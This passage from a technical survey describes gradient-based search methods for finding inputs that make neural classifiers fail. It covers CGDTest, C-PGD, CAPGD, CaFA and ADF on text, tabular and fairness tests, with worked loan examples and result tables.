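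The scale problem affects line 11. Suppose a tester runs it on the loan record in original units with $\alpha = 0.1$. The model's own gradient is negligible by comparison. The first three steps lower the term from 41 months to 38.9, 36.3 and then 33.0, overshooting 36, and the fourth raises it to 37.1. Over these four steps, the instalment moves by less than half a unit. A smaller $\alpha$ would stop the swings but make the instalment change even more slowly.

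Nagisetty and colleagues write, in both the main text and the appendix, that they use Łukasiewicz logic, but the rules they print are DL2's: a sum for "and" and a product for "or". *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022) treats Łukasiewicz logic and DL2 as different translations, and the difference would affect line 4. If two alternatives each fall short by 0.4 on a 0-to-1 scale, the product gives a penalty of 0.16, but the Łukasiewicz "or" gives 0, so the loop could stop at an input that satisfies neither. The printed rules are therefore the better choice for rebuilding the tool.

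Nagisetty and colleagues also contrast CGDTest, which searches for inputs, with DL2, which they describe as a method for training networks. But DL2's queries search for inputs too, so CGDTest is less novel than this contrast suggests. Its novelty lies mostly in the simple combined step and in the tests on text.

On images, CGDTest's main advantage was the range of rules it accepted. Each tool's score was its total running time plus twice the time limit for every failure, so lower is better. Under an ordinary limit on pixel changes, CGDTest scored 18,476 seconds and AutoAttack, a strong set of image attacks, scored 17,459. In another test, which allowed only small spatial distortions of the image, CGDTest scored 45,171 and the next best tool, a genetic search, scored 761,187. The established gradient attacks in the comparison, including AutoAttack, could not take the distortion rule as input.

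### CGDTest on text and tables

For text, CGDTest edits only named entities, such as the names of people and places. The procedure has five steps:

1. Software marks the named entities in the text.
2. An encoder turns the text into a vector of fixed length, with padding at the end, so that the program knows which entries belong to the names.
3. A rule requires every other entry to stay as it was, with a penalty equal to the sum of the differences.
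4. The gradient search changes the vector until the classifier gives the wrong label.
5. A decoder turns the vector back into text, and the program discards the result if the words outside the names have changed too much.

The last step is necessary because the decoder sometimes fails to return the original text even when given an unaltered vector. The penalty in step 3 is an indirect way to keep entries fixed, since masking their gradients would do so exactly.

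Nagisetty and colleagues tried this on 100 tweets and one classifier, built on the final layers of BERT, that labels tweets as offensive or not. They compared it with five text attacks. The strongest of these was particle swarm search, a gradient-free method in which many candidate texts move towards the best ones found so far.

| Method | Success rate | Time score (seconds, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
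| CGDTest | 73% | 32,604 |
| Particle swarm | 74% | 33,344 |
| HotFlip | 67% | 41,440 |
| Pruthi | 64% | 44,495 |
| TextFooler | 59% | 51,617 |
| DeepWordBug | 56% | 55,222 |

The one-tweet difference between the top two methods is meaningless, and the six-tweet lead over HotFlip could also be chance. The speed difference is probably real and larger than it appears from the scores. If the ten-minute limit from the image tests also applied here, CGDTest's 27 failures account for 32,400 of its 32,604 seconds. That leaves about 3 seconds per success, compared with about 29 for particle swarm search.

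Changing only names keeps sentences grammatical, but it makes the test narrow because tweets without names can't be changed. Swapping a name can also change the right answer. For example, "Rover is a dog" is harmless, but it becomes an insult if a politician's name replaces Rover's. Nagisetty and colleagues argue that such edits often leave the meaning intact, but they report no check by human readers, so some of the 73 successes may be correct answers to tweets whose meaning changed.

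They also write that CGDTest can construct inputs for tables, but they report no experiment on records with categories or linked columns. The appendix defines a fairness rule, which looks for two similar people whom a model treats differently, and lists it among five constraints used in the experiments, but the results cover only the other four. The tool first appeared in Nagisetty's (2021) master's thesis, *Domain Knowledge Guided Testing and Training of Neural Networks*, whose listed contributions include tests on 26 networks but do not mention tables. The claim about tables is plausible because the algorithm accepts any numeric input, but it remains untested.

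### C-PGD

Simonetto and colleagues tested penalties on tables. In their method, constrained projected gradient descent (C-PGD), a tester first writes the table's rules in a small language. A rule can compare two numeric expressions (with <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ or >), require a feature to take one of several listed values, or join two simpler rules with "and" or "or". A numeric expression can be a constant, a feature, a feature's value in the seed, or any two expressions added, subtracted, multiplied or divided. Because expressions can refer to the seed, a tester can also write rules about how features change, for example that the number of network connections must not fall below its original value.

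The loan rules fit this language directly, as "term ∈ {36, 60}" and "instalment = amount / term". So does the equation that a real lender uses. In data from Lending Club, an American loan company, the instalment $I$ depends on the loan amount $L$, the interest rate per month $R$ and the number of months $T$:

$$I = \frac{L \cdot R(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

At 1% a month, a loan of 12,000 over 36 months costs 398.57 a month.

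C-PGD uses the penalties described above, with the minimum for "or" and a tiny margin for "less than". It then subtracts them from the loss that PGD tries to raise, and takes its steps in the direction of

$$\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L - \sum_i \nabla_x\, \text{penalty}(x, \omega_i)\right)$$

where $\omega_i$ is the $i$-th rule. Not every rule enters this sum. To keep the search manageable, C-PGD includes only convex penalties, meaning those whose graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. A repair function corrects the features in the remaining rules after each step. Of the four rules in the loan table above, only the last one, that the home entries add up to 1, has a convex penalty. In a table like that, repair does most of the work.

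Simonetto and colleagues compared C-PGD with plain PGD, and with PGD followed by a mathematical solver that searches for a valid record near PGD's result. They used two small neural networks. One predicted whether 4,000 Lending Club borrowers would repay, from 47 features with 10 relation constraints. The other detected traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers) in the CTU-13 dataset, which has 756 features and 360 relation constraints. The table gives the share of seeds for which each method produced a valid record, a record that fooled the model, and a record that did both.

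| Data | Method | Valid | Fools the model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% |
| Loans | PGD, then solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% |
| Loans | C-PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| Botnet traffic | PGD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Botnet traffic | PGD, then solver | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Botnet traffic | C-PGD | 0% | 17.57% | 0% |

On the loans, C-PGD was the only one of the three to produce any usable test inputs. Doubling the number of steps from 1,000 to 2,000 raised its success rate only from 9.85% to 10.75%. On the botnet traffic, the penalties made C-PGD fool the model far less often than PGD did, and it still produced no valid records.

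A later test on newer networks was even less favourable. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested C-PGD on five types of network designed for tables and counted every invalid record as a failed attack. On the loans and the botnet traffic, the accuracy of all five stayed the same to one decimal place. On a set of phishing addresses, accuracy fell by 0 to 4.9 percentage points.

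### When the two objectives conflict

One objection to penalties is that they interfere with the search for failures. Simonetto and colleagues blamed this for the botnet result, arguing that 360 penalty terms produced gradients in different and sometimes opposite directions. The loan figures also fit the objection. If validity and fooling the model were independent, about 13.6% of seeds (61.68% of 22.03%) would have yielded both, but only 9.85% did.

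It is hard to balance the penalties against the model's risk score. In the earlier example, the score rose by 0.02 for each month of term and by 0.01 for each unit of instalment. At the invalid loan record, the penalties with the minimum rule rise by 8.14 per month and by 1 per unit of instalment. Suppose the tester multiplies the penalties by a weight $\lambda$ and takes sign steps to raise the score. If $\lambda$ is 1, the penalties determine the step direction for both columns. If $\lambda$ is 0.001, the score determines both directions and the rules have no effect. If $\lambda$ is 0.005, the penalties determine the direction for the term and the score determines it for the instalment. C-PGD's published formula has no adjustable weight, so in effect $\lambda$ is always 1.

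Even a well-chosen weight does not guarantee a valid record. An equation may never hold exactly if the steps have a fixed size. For example, if each step lowers the instalment by 1, the gap of 57.32 shrinks to 0.32 after 57 steps and then alternates between −0.68 and 0.32. Nagisetty and colleagues acknowledge that their search can also get stuck in a local minimum even when a solution exists.

Conflicting objectives do not fully explain C-PGD's poor results. Simonetto and colleagues suspected in 2024 that its fixed schedule of step sizes, its single starting point and its failure to check the rules between steps also contributed. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) adds that C-PGD returns its last record even if an earlier one was better. CAPGD, a revision described in the next section, keeps the penalties but changes the search. It does much better on the loans and phishing addresses,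 but not on the botnet traffic. The penalties can also work well without a combined gradient. A genetic search that treats them as a separate objective produced valid failures for 97.48% of the loan seeds and all of the botnet seeds.

Penalties can express rules that are hard to enforce by projection. A tester can write the instalment equation as a penalty in one line, but a projection has to find the nearest record that satisfies the equation, and there is no simple formula for that. Adding a rule means adding a term to the loss, and the same algorithm works on another table once the tester writes that table's rules. Testers still convert rules into penalties for these reasons. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) does so to test large models pretrained for use on many different tables.

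The lack of a guarantee also matters less because finished records are easy to check. A record with zero total penalty satisfies every rule the tester wrote down, and the tester can discard all other records. A weak search therefore wastes time and misses failures, but the tester can avoid reporting impossible records as failures.

It helps to use penalties for as few constraints as possible. For one of their image queries, Fischer and colleagues would have needed 6,144 penalty terms just to keep every pixel between 0 and 255. They passed those limits to the optimiser as fixed bounds instead, which left 11 terms in the loss. When training networks, they also removed from the loss any constraint with an efficient projection, such as a limit on the size of a change, and enforced it with PGD.

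## Keeping table records valid by typed steps, repair and projection

A penalty for broken rules steers the search toward valid records, but the search may still end with an invalid one. A tester can instead correct the record directly. A typed step changes each column in a way that suits its type, repair recomputes a column from an equation, and projection moves the record to a nearby one that satisfies the rules. The tester can apply these operations after every step or once at the end. They can guarantee that the record satisfies the rules, but they usually don't take the model's output into account, so the corrected record may no longer cause the model to make a mistake.

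### Typed steps in TabPGD

TabPGD is the search inside CaFA, the attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues. It adapts PGD to columns with different types and scales. If $R_i$ is the width of column $i$'s range, TabPGD starts from a random valid record near the seed and repeats these steps up to 100 times:

1. Compute the input gradient.
2. Move each numeric column by $\alpha R_i$ in the direction that raises the loss.
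3. Round the columns that hold whole numbers.
4. Add the gradient entries for the categories to a running total, and give each categorical column the category with the highest total.
5. Clip each numeric column to its legal range and to within $\varepsilon R_i$ of the seed.
6. Stop if the model's answer is wrong.

Ben-Tov and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 1/30 and $\alpha$ to a hundredth of that. In the loan table, where amounts run from 1,000 to 41,000 and instalments from 0 to 1,200, each step would move the amount by 13.33 and the instalment by 0.40. The whole search could move the amount by at most 1,333 and the instalment by at most 40. Each limit is 1/30 of its column's range, whereas ordinary PGD would move both columns by the same number of units.

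Small steps can leave whole numbers unchanged. If ages run from 18 to 90, a step is 0.024 years, so an age of 42 becomes 42.024 and rounds back to 42 every time. The paper's text describes rounding to the closest integer, but its pseudocode uses the symbol for rounding up, which would let the age rise but never fall. A new implementation of TabPGD would do better to carry the fraction forward or move by at least one whole unit. The limit can also rule out any change, since a count that runs from 0 to 20 can move by at most 0.67.

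For categories, the running total stops the choice from switching back and forth. Suppose the gradient entries for rent, own and mortgage over three steps are as follows.

| Step | Gradient (rent, own, mortgage) | Running total | Choice by latest gradient | Choice by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.6, 0.2) | own | own |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.1, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.7, 0.6) | mortgage | own |
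| 3 | (0.1, 0.5, 0.2) | (0.4, 1.2, 0.8) | own | own |

This is the swap estimate averaged over several points, and it has the same weakness over long jumps. TabPGD also doesn't compare the alternatives by running the model on them. It switches category whenever another has a higher total, however small the difference. The $\varepsilon$ limit doesn't restrict these switches because it covers only numeric columns.

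Some networks represent categories with embeddings instead of one-hot vectors. For TabNet, a transformer-based network for tables, Ben-Tov and colleagues moved the embedding along the gradient, then chose the category whose embedding was nearest to the result. They searched for the step size that worked best.

### Freezing the least useful columns

TabPGD can change every column a little, including columns that contribute almost nothing to the wrong answer. An extension called CWL0, based on an attack by Carlini and Wagner, removes the unnecessary changes. After each TabPGD run, it gives every column the score

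$$p_i = \frac{g_i \cdot \delta_i}{R_i}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient and $\delta_i$ is the change to the column. The score estimates how much the change raised the loss. For a categorical column, CWL0 adds up the scores of its one-hot entries. It then freezes the lowest-scoring column at its seed value and runs TabPGD again, up to 30 times or until it can make no further improvement.

Suppose TabPGD has raised the loan amount by 3% of its range and changed home status from rent to own. The slope for the amount is 2, so the amount scores $0.03 \times 2 = 0.06$. The gradient for home status is (0.1, 0.5, 0.2), so that change scores $-0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4$. Because the amount has the lower score, CWL0 freezes it at 12,000 and checks whether changing home status alone is enough.

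Freezing columns also helps keep records valid. A seed already satisfies the rules, so a search that changes fewer columns has fewer chances to break them. On a ten-feature table of web pages, half of them phishing pages, freezing raised the share of records that satisfied the relation constraints from 19.4% to 49.6%, even though the search had no access to those constraints. The valid records that fooled the model had 2.1 changed columns on average, down from 5.5.

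### Projection with a logic solver

CaFA enforces relation constraints only after TabPGD has finished. It translates the constraints into a logical formula and passes it to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make the formula true. Z3 may change only the few columns that CaFA releases, and the rest keep the values TabPGD gave them. Extra conditions in the formula ensure that the released columns keep valid types, stay within their ranges and change no more than allowed.

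CaFA releases the least constrained columns first, because a solution is more likely to exist if the solver can keep the heavily constrained columns unchanged. It uses binary search to release as few columns as possible, up to half of them. With ten columns, it could first release three. If Z3 finds a solution, CaFA tries fewer, and if not, it tries four or five. This takes at most three solver calls. Binary search works here because the release order is fixed, so releasing one more column never removes a solution.

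The solver has no access to the model, so its correction can undo the failure. The earlier risk score adds 0.02 per month of term and 0.01 per unit of instalment, and the model rejects anything above 4.2. The seed, with 36 months and an instalment of 333.33, scores 4.05 and is correctly accepted. The search raises the instalment to 350, which raises the score to 4.22. The amount stays at 12,000, so the record breaks the instalment equation. If CaFA lets the solver change only the instalment, the solver must set it back to 333.33, which restores the seed. If it can change only the amount, it sets that to 12,600, and the valid record still scores 4.22. If it can change both, it may return either of these records or one in between.

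The table shows the effect on the phishing data. The relation constraints here are denial constraints, which list combinations of conditions that should not occur together. Software mined them from the training data. The model is a neural network with five hidden layers.

| Method | Satisfies the constraints | Fools the model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.3% | 100% | 0.3% |
| PGD, then solver | 6.5% | 95.8% | 2.3% |
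| C-PGD | 3.7% | 99.4% | 3.4% |
| TabPGD | 19.4% | 99.8% | 19.3% |
| TabPGD, then solver | 88.5% | 78.5% | 67.0% |
| TabPGD with freezing | 49.6% | 94.0% | 47.4% |
| TabPGD with freezing, then solver | 93.3% | 63.5% | 58.5% |

With projection, TabPGD caused about a fifth fewer wrong answers, but its feasible success rate more than tripled. Some records stayed invalid because the solver sometimes finds no solution when half of the columns are held fixed. Projection helped PGD little, presumably because PGD had broken too many rules for the solver to correct under that restriction.

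Freezing helped before projection, but with projection it lowered the rate from 67.0% to 58.5%. On two other tables, freezing changed the rate with projection by no more than about a percentage point, leaving it at roughly 28% for bank customers and 32% for incomes. Freezing is therefore most useful when the tester has no list of relation constraints or needs tests that change few columns.

### CaFA under looser rules

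Ben-Tov and colleagues also used rules mined with an algorithm by Leslie Valiant. Each rule lists one value per column and requires a record to match at least one of them. The table below gives the feasible success rates with projection onto these rules and without access to them during the attack.

| Data | Method | With access | Without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Tuned PGD | 67.1% | 3.3% |
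| Phishing | TabPGD | 82.5% | 54.7% |
| Phishing | TabPGD with freezing | 87.6% | 77.7% |
| Bank customers | PGD | 26.9% | 54.3% |
| Bank customers | TabPGD with freezing | 87.8% | 68.2% |
| Incomes | PGD | 51.2% | 24.5% |
| Incomes | TabPGD with freezing | 83.2% | 79.9% |

On the phishing data, most of CaFA's success came before projection. Projection with the solver raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points for CaFA and 64 for PGD. When the rules were available, all the final records satisfied them, so the 12.4% of attempts in which CaFA failed produced valid records that the model classified correctly.

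The PGD result for bank customers looks odd. Projection should leave valid records unchanged, so it should not have halved the rate. The two runs probably used different settings.

An earlier attack by Sheatsley and colleagues reached only 60% on the phishing data under these rules, and they concluded that constraints make models considerably harder to fool. CaFA's higher rate suggests that the earlier result was partly due to a weaker attack. But CaFA's 87.6% doesn't measure how often a real page could fool the detector, because Valiant's rules let many impossible records through. Under the denial constraints, CaFA reached 58.5%.

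In 2026, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* applied CaFA to the same three tables to compare neural networks with kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to training examples. Taken together, its tests on images and tables indicated that kernel machines lose accuracy more gradually than neural networks as the permitted change grows.

### How CAPGD improves the search

To turn C-PGD into CAPGD, Simonetto and colleagues added four mechanisms to the search.

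**Adaptive step size.** CAPGD adjusts its step size as it runs, whereas C-PGD follows a fixed schedule. CAPGD starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$, long enough to cross the whole permitted region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint, or if the step was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. With ten steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. All three moves before the first checkpoint must raise the loss to avoid a halving, because two out of three is only 67%.

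**Momentum.** Each move combines the new gradient step with part of the previous move. If $z$ is the point that an ordinary gradient step would reach, CAPGD goes to

$$x^{t+1} = x^t + 0.75\,(z - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})$$

and pulls the result back if it lies too far from the seed. Suppose a rescaled column has moved from 0.20 to 0.30, and the gradient now points to 0.28. Without momentum the column would fall to 0.28, but CAPGD moves it to $0.30 - 0.015 + 0.025 = 0.31$. A single reversal of the gradient slows the movement without turning it around.

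CAPGD runs once from the seed and once from a random point in the permitted region. The second run helps when searching from the seed leads to a local optimum with only invalid records.

**Repair.** After each step, CAPGD recomputes any column that a rule defines by an equation in terms of other columns. Simonetto and colleagues present this repair operator as new, although their own formula for C-PGD also includes one. CAPGD returns the repaired record with the best loss.

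### Repairing the loan record

In the earlier example, rounding and repairing the invalid loan record gave back the seed, because the amount had not changed. If the gradient step also raises the amount to 12,900, typed rounding and repair produce a new valid record.

| Column | Seed | After the gradient step | After rounding | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 12,000 | 12,900 | 12,900 | 12,900 |
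| Term | 36 | 41 | 36 | 36 |
| Home status | rent | (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) | rent | rent |
| Instalment | 333.33 | 350 | 350 | 358.33 |

The new record scores 4.30 on the risk model above, so the model rejects it. The order of operations matters because computing the instalment before rounding the term would give 12,900 / 41 = 314.63, which matches neither permitted term.

Repair can also push a record outside the permitted distance. Changing the term to 60 months at the original amount lowers the instalment from 333.33 to 200. That change is 11% of the instalment's range, well beyond TabPGD's limit of 3.3%. A strict limit on every column would rule out the only other term the lender offers. CAPGD applies its distance limit before it repairs the record, so the tester has to check the distance again at the end. A sensible alternative is to limit only the columns that the tester chooses freely and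 let the computed ones take whatever values result.

Repair can also undo the search's progress. The risk model uses the term and the instalment but not the amount, so its gradient is zero for the amount. Each step raises the instalment, and each repair sets it back to 333.33. Adding a penalty for violating the equation doesn't help, because the equation holds after each repair and the penalty's gradient is then usually zero.

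The tester can fix this by replacing the instalment in the score with amount / term before computing the gradient. The amount's slope is then 0.01/36, or about 0.00028 per unit, so increasing the amount by 900 raises the score by 0.25. Real models usually take the amount as an input too, but the ordinary gradient still omits the amount's effect on the instalment.

### CAPGD compared with C-PGD

Simonetto and colleagues tested CAPGD on the same five kinds of network as C-PGD and again counted invalid records as failed attacks. They attacked only records from the class that matters most in each task, such as phishing addresses or loans the borrower failed to repay. The table gives accuracy on those records.

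| Data | Model | Before any attack | After C-PGD | After CAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses (URL) | TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% |
| Phishing addresses (URL) | STG | 93.3% | 93.3% | 72.6% |
| Credit (Lending Club) | RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% |
| Credit (Lending Club) | STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% |
| Intensive-care patients | TabNet | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% |

A tester using C-PGD would have judged the RLN credit model completely robust, although CAPGD could fool the model on almost every record it had classified correctly. Across all the data, CAPGD succeeded on 6,597 seeds where both C-PGD and LowProFool, another gradient attack, failed. CAPGD also succeeded on all 132 seeds where C-PGD did. The penalties alone were therefore not the main obstacle on these tables. However, CAPGD made no difference on the botnet data.

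The results also depended heavily on the model. STG, which learns which columns to use, kept most of its accuracy, but that could be because the model is robust or because the gradient attack was weak.

Simonetto and colleagues then removed one component at a time. In the table below, a higher accuracy means that the attack became weaker.

| Data and model | Full CAPGD | No repair at each step | No start from the seed | No random start | No adaptive step |
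|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 10.9% | 10.9% | 11.8% | 12.6% | 34.6% |
| Credit, TabTransformer | 27.1% | 38.3% | 38.0% | 38.0% | 44.4% |
| Credit, RLN | 0.2% | 5.3% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Credit, TabNet | 6.3% | 30.4% | 33.1% | 10.8% | 7.3% |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 10.2% | 10.1% | 20.7% | 17.5% | 42.3% |

The adaptive step made the largest difference on the URL and intensive-care data. Repair mattered only on the credit data, which includes the instalment equation. The URL rules, such as the rule that a hostname cannot be longer than its address, give repair no column to recompute. On such data, CAPGD depends on penalties to keep records valid. No variant removed momentum, so its contribution is unknown.

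### Repair during the search or filtering afterwards

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how many valid records with a changed prediction a tester misses by running an unconstrained attack and discarding invalid records instead of repairing them. They first ran CAPGD without constraints on a neural network for each of several financial tables and kept only the valid records that changed the model's prediction. In a second version, they repaired the records after every step by overwriting the instalment with the value from the loan formula or keeping only the largest entry of each one-hot category. A third version also masked the columns that a borrower or fraudster could not alter, such as credit-bureau records. The table gives the average number of valid records with a changed prediction over three runs.

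| Data | Filtering afterwards | Repair during the search | Repair and masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments (Sparkov) | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, a tester who filtered out invalid records after the attack would have concluded that valid records could almost never fool the model. With repair and masking, the attack changed the prediction on about a tenth of the test set. CAPGD's published algorithm already repairs columns defined by equations, so the comparison on the loan data largely shows the effect of switching that repair on.

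Masking produced more valid failures on the loans, even though it gave the search fewer columns to change, because it raised the share of changed predictions that were valid from 73.2% to 100%. The total number of changed predictions was about 2,830 with or without masking, so the mask didn't help the search find new failures. It probably stopped the search from breaking other rules, such as the one that a borrower's open accounts cannot outnumber their total accounts.

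On the online payments, masking removed nearly all the failures. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model relied mostly on columns a fraudster can't control. The 4.3 figure is the relevant one for a tester who wants to know whether a fraudster could get past the model, while 93.7 is more informative for finding any valid record that the model gets wrong.

The one-hot repair in these tests could not produce a new category. The search could change each entry by at most 0.1, so the entry for the seed's category stayed at 0.9 or above and the others stayed at 0.1 or below. Keeping the largest entry therefore always restored the original category, so the failures must have come from changes to the numeric columns. TabPGD can change categories because it exempts them from its distance limit.

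Some recent work enforces fewer of these rules. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses CAPGD's momentum and adaptive steps to test large pretrained tabular models. It trains a small network to imitate each model's output probabilities, then follows the small network's gradient. But it leaves out repair and enforces no type or relation constraints, so its success rates count changed predictions even when the records are invalid. In their network intrusion tests, Silva and colleagues applied corrections only within single columns. Such corrections would miss an instalment that doesn't match the loan's other columns.

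### When a rule has more than one repair

An equation that defines a column determines its value, but an inequality usually allows more than one value. In the phishing data, one column gives the share of a page's links that are empty or lead back to the same page, and another gives the share that lead to other sites. Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote down the rule that the two shares cannot add up to more than 1. Suppose a gradient step produces shares of 0.7 and 0.5. Their total of 1.2 breaks the rule, but neither column has a formula that gives its correct value.

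The tester could lower either share or both. Suppose the loss has a slope of 1 for the empty share and 3 for the external share.

| Repair | Empty share | External share | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the empty share | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Lower both equally | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Lower the external share | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

Lowering both equally gives the nearest valid record by L2 distance, so a standard projection would choose it. Lowering only the empty share preserves more of the loss and is more likely to keep the model's answer wrong. A logic solver could return any of the three, or a record with an even lower total. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest that future projections should account for misclassification. Until then, a tester can generate several valid repairs, run the model on each and keep those it still misclassifies.

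Rules that share columns are even harder to enforce. If the lender also caps instalments at 340, the repaired loan record, with an amount of 12,900 and an instalment of 358.33, exceeds the cap. Clipping the instalment to 340 violates the equation, and recomputing it gives 358.33 again, so a program that alternates between the two corrections never finishes.

Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, met the same kind of conflict when they corrected synthetic tables. Their program first repairs equations, then projects the record onto the linear inequalities while keeping every column that appears in an equation fixed. When they reversed the order, violations that the program had already corrected could return. With the original order, they measured no violations of the rules they had kept and could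 apply, on tables from four kinds of generator.

That order alone does not solve the loan example, because the capped instalment is part of an equation and would stay fixed. The tester can rewrite the cap as a limit on the amount of 12,240 for 36 months or 20,400 for 60. One simple repair is then to lower the amount to 12,240, which gives an instalment of 340 and a score of 4.12. Another is to extend the term to 60 months, which gives an instalment of 215 and a score of 3.35. Both records are valid, but the model accepts both, so neither is a failure.

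For inequalities that are hard to rewrite, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, return to penalties but let their weights change during the search. If a record breaks a rule by an amount $v$, the method adds

$$\lambda v + \frac{\rho}{2} v^2$$

to the quantity it minimises and raises $\lambda$ for as long as the rule stays broken. For the two link shares, $v$ is 0.2. With $\rho = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, the slope of this term is 0.2, and raising $\lambda$ by 0.2 doubles it. The pressure to satisfy the rule therefore keeps growing, unlike in C-PGD, where every penalty has a fixed weight.

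The same objective includes the size of the change and a requirement that the model answer wrongly, so the model influences which repair the search chooses. Nishad and colleagues mainly searched for a single change that works on many records. They report success rates 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points above the strongest earlier method, counting only records that satisfied the constraints. The method accepts any differentiable rule, but it treats every change as a real number, so whole numbers and categories would still need typed rounding.

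## Searching for failures other than a wrong label

Most of the searches so far looked for inputs that a model labels wrongly. But a gradient search only needs a differentiable score to follow and an oracle to check the finished input, and the oracle doesn't have to use a correct label. DeepXplore's oracle was disagreement between models, and ADAPT scored text by how strongly it activated an internal feature.

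Testers can also look for decisions that change with a person's sex or race, or for outputs that are far too long. Neither check compares the model's answer with the seed's label, so the test remains valid even if the search changes the input's correct answer.

### Individual discrimination

A protected attribute is one that should not affect a decision for legal or ethical reasons, such as age, race or sex. Suppose a lender's model accepts a 42-year-old man who earns 38,000 and rents, but rejects a woman whose record is otherwise identical. At least one of the two decisions is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing which one, or whether either applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this individual discrimination, and they call the two records a discriminatory pair.

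*Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Adversarial Discrimination Finder (ADF), a program that uses gradients to find such pairs. To check a record, ADF makes a copy for every other value of the protected attribute and runs the model on each copy. If all the decisions agree, ADF changes the other columns until the decisions differ.

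It does this in a global phase, which starts from real records. ADF clusters the data first so that the seeds cover different kinds of people. For each seed, it repeats these steps up to ten times:

1. Choose the copy whose output differs most from the seed's.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss for both records.
3. Find the unprotected columns in which the two gradients have the same sign, and move both records one unit in that direction.
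4. Clip every column to its legal range and check the new pair.

These steps push both records towards the decision boundary, where the model switches from one answer to the other. Suppose the model accepts scores above 0, and the man scores 0.9 and the woman 0.6. If each step lowers both scores by 0.4, they are 0.1 and −0.2 after two steps, and the model accepts only the man. A step that lowered both by 1.0 would put both scores below 0 at once, and ADF would miss the difference. Choosing the copy with the largest difference in output makes such a miss less likely.

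The loss in step 2 uses the seed's true label, although the oracle doesn't need it. If the model already misclassifies the seed, raising this loss moves the record away from the boundary. Using the model's prediction as the label would avoid this problem and let ADF run on unlabelled data.

The local phase then looks for more pairs around each one found. It tries to keep the two decisions different, so it prefers columns that have little effect on the output. If $g_a$ and $g'_a$ are the gradient entries for column $a$ in the two records, ADF picks that column with a probability proportional to

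$$\frac{1}{|g_a| + |g'_a|}$$

Three columns with sums of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 are chosen with probabilities of 59%, 29% and 12%. ADF moves the chosen column up or down by one unit at random and checks the pair again.

One of the paper's examples uses a model that predicts from census data whether an adult earns more than $50,000. The model made the same prediction for a man's record and a copy with the sex changed to female. A single global step changed five columns, including weekly hours, which rose from 40 to 41, and the two predictions then differed. They still differed after a local step returned the hours to 40.

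The same global step changed native country from 100, the code for a missing value, to 39, the highest legal code. ADF stores categories as whole numbers and treats neighbouring codes as similar, although the numbering is as arbitrary as a token's position in a vocabulary. Clipping keeps the value in each column legal, but ADF doesn't enforce any relation constraints.

### ADF's results on tables and text

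Zhang and colleagues compared ADF with two earlier methods, Aequitas and symbolic generation, on the census data, German credit records and a Portuguese bank's marketing data. Aequitas finds its first pairs by random sampling, then learns which columns are worth changing, but it chooses columns with the same probabilities for every record. Symbolic generation fits a small decision tree to the model's behaviour around an input and uses a solver to find inputs that follow other branches. The researchers left out Themis, which only samples at random, because earlier work had found it much less effective.

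The table shows how many discriminatory records Aequitas and ADF found in full runs, and how long each method took to find 1,000. The full runs allowed 1,000 global tries (600 for the credit data) and 1,000 local tries around each pair found.

| Data and protected attribute | Aequitas, full run | ADF, full run | Aequitas, time for 1,000 | Symbolic generation, time for 1,000 | ADF, time for 1,000 |
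|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 6,045 | 256,980 | 173 s | 720 s | 59 s |
| Census, race | 4,737 | 139,179 | 129 s | 506 s | 66 s |
| Census, gender | 2,930 | 47,644 | 158 s | 2,128 s | 79 s |
| Bank, age | 8,949 | 364,758 | 191 s | 522 s | 107 s |
| Credit, age | 38,479 | 233,664 | 176 s | 322 s | 65 s |
| Credit, gender | 4,996 | 73,497 | 156 s | 477 s | 103 s |

ADF found about 25 times as many discriminatory records as Aequitas on average, but it was only 1.5 to 2.9 times as fast. Much of the difference in counts arose because ADF found more pairs in the global phase and so ran many more local searches. On the census data with age as the protected attribute, 658 global finds led to 256,980 records, about 390 for each. Many of these records probably share a cause, as with DeepXplore's disagreements.

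ADF was much faster than symbolic generation, finding 6.5 times as many discriminatory records on average in 500 seconds. The share of tries that succeeded was similar, at 42.8% for ADF and 41.5% for symbolic generation.

For text, the testers have to list the protected words themselves. The list for countries has 160 entries. ADF picks one of the other words and replaces it with one of its ten most similar words. One version borrows HotFlip's swap estimate, but applies it to the difference between the two texts. If $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients at the same word in both texts, it chooses the replacement that maximises

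$$|(g - g') \cdot (e' - e)|$$

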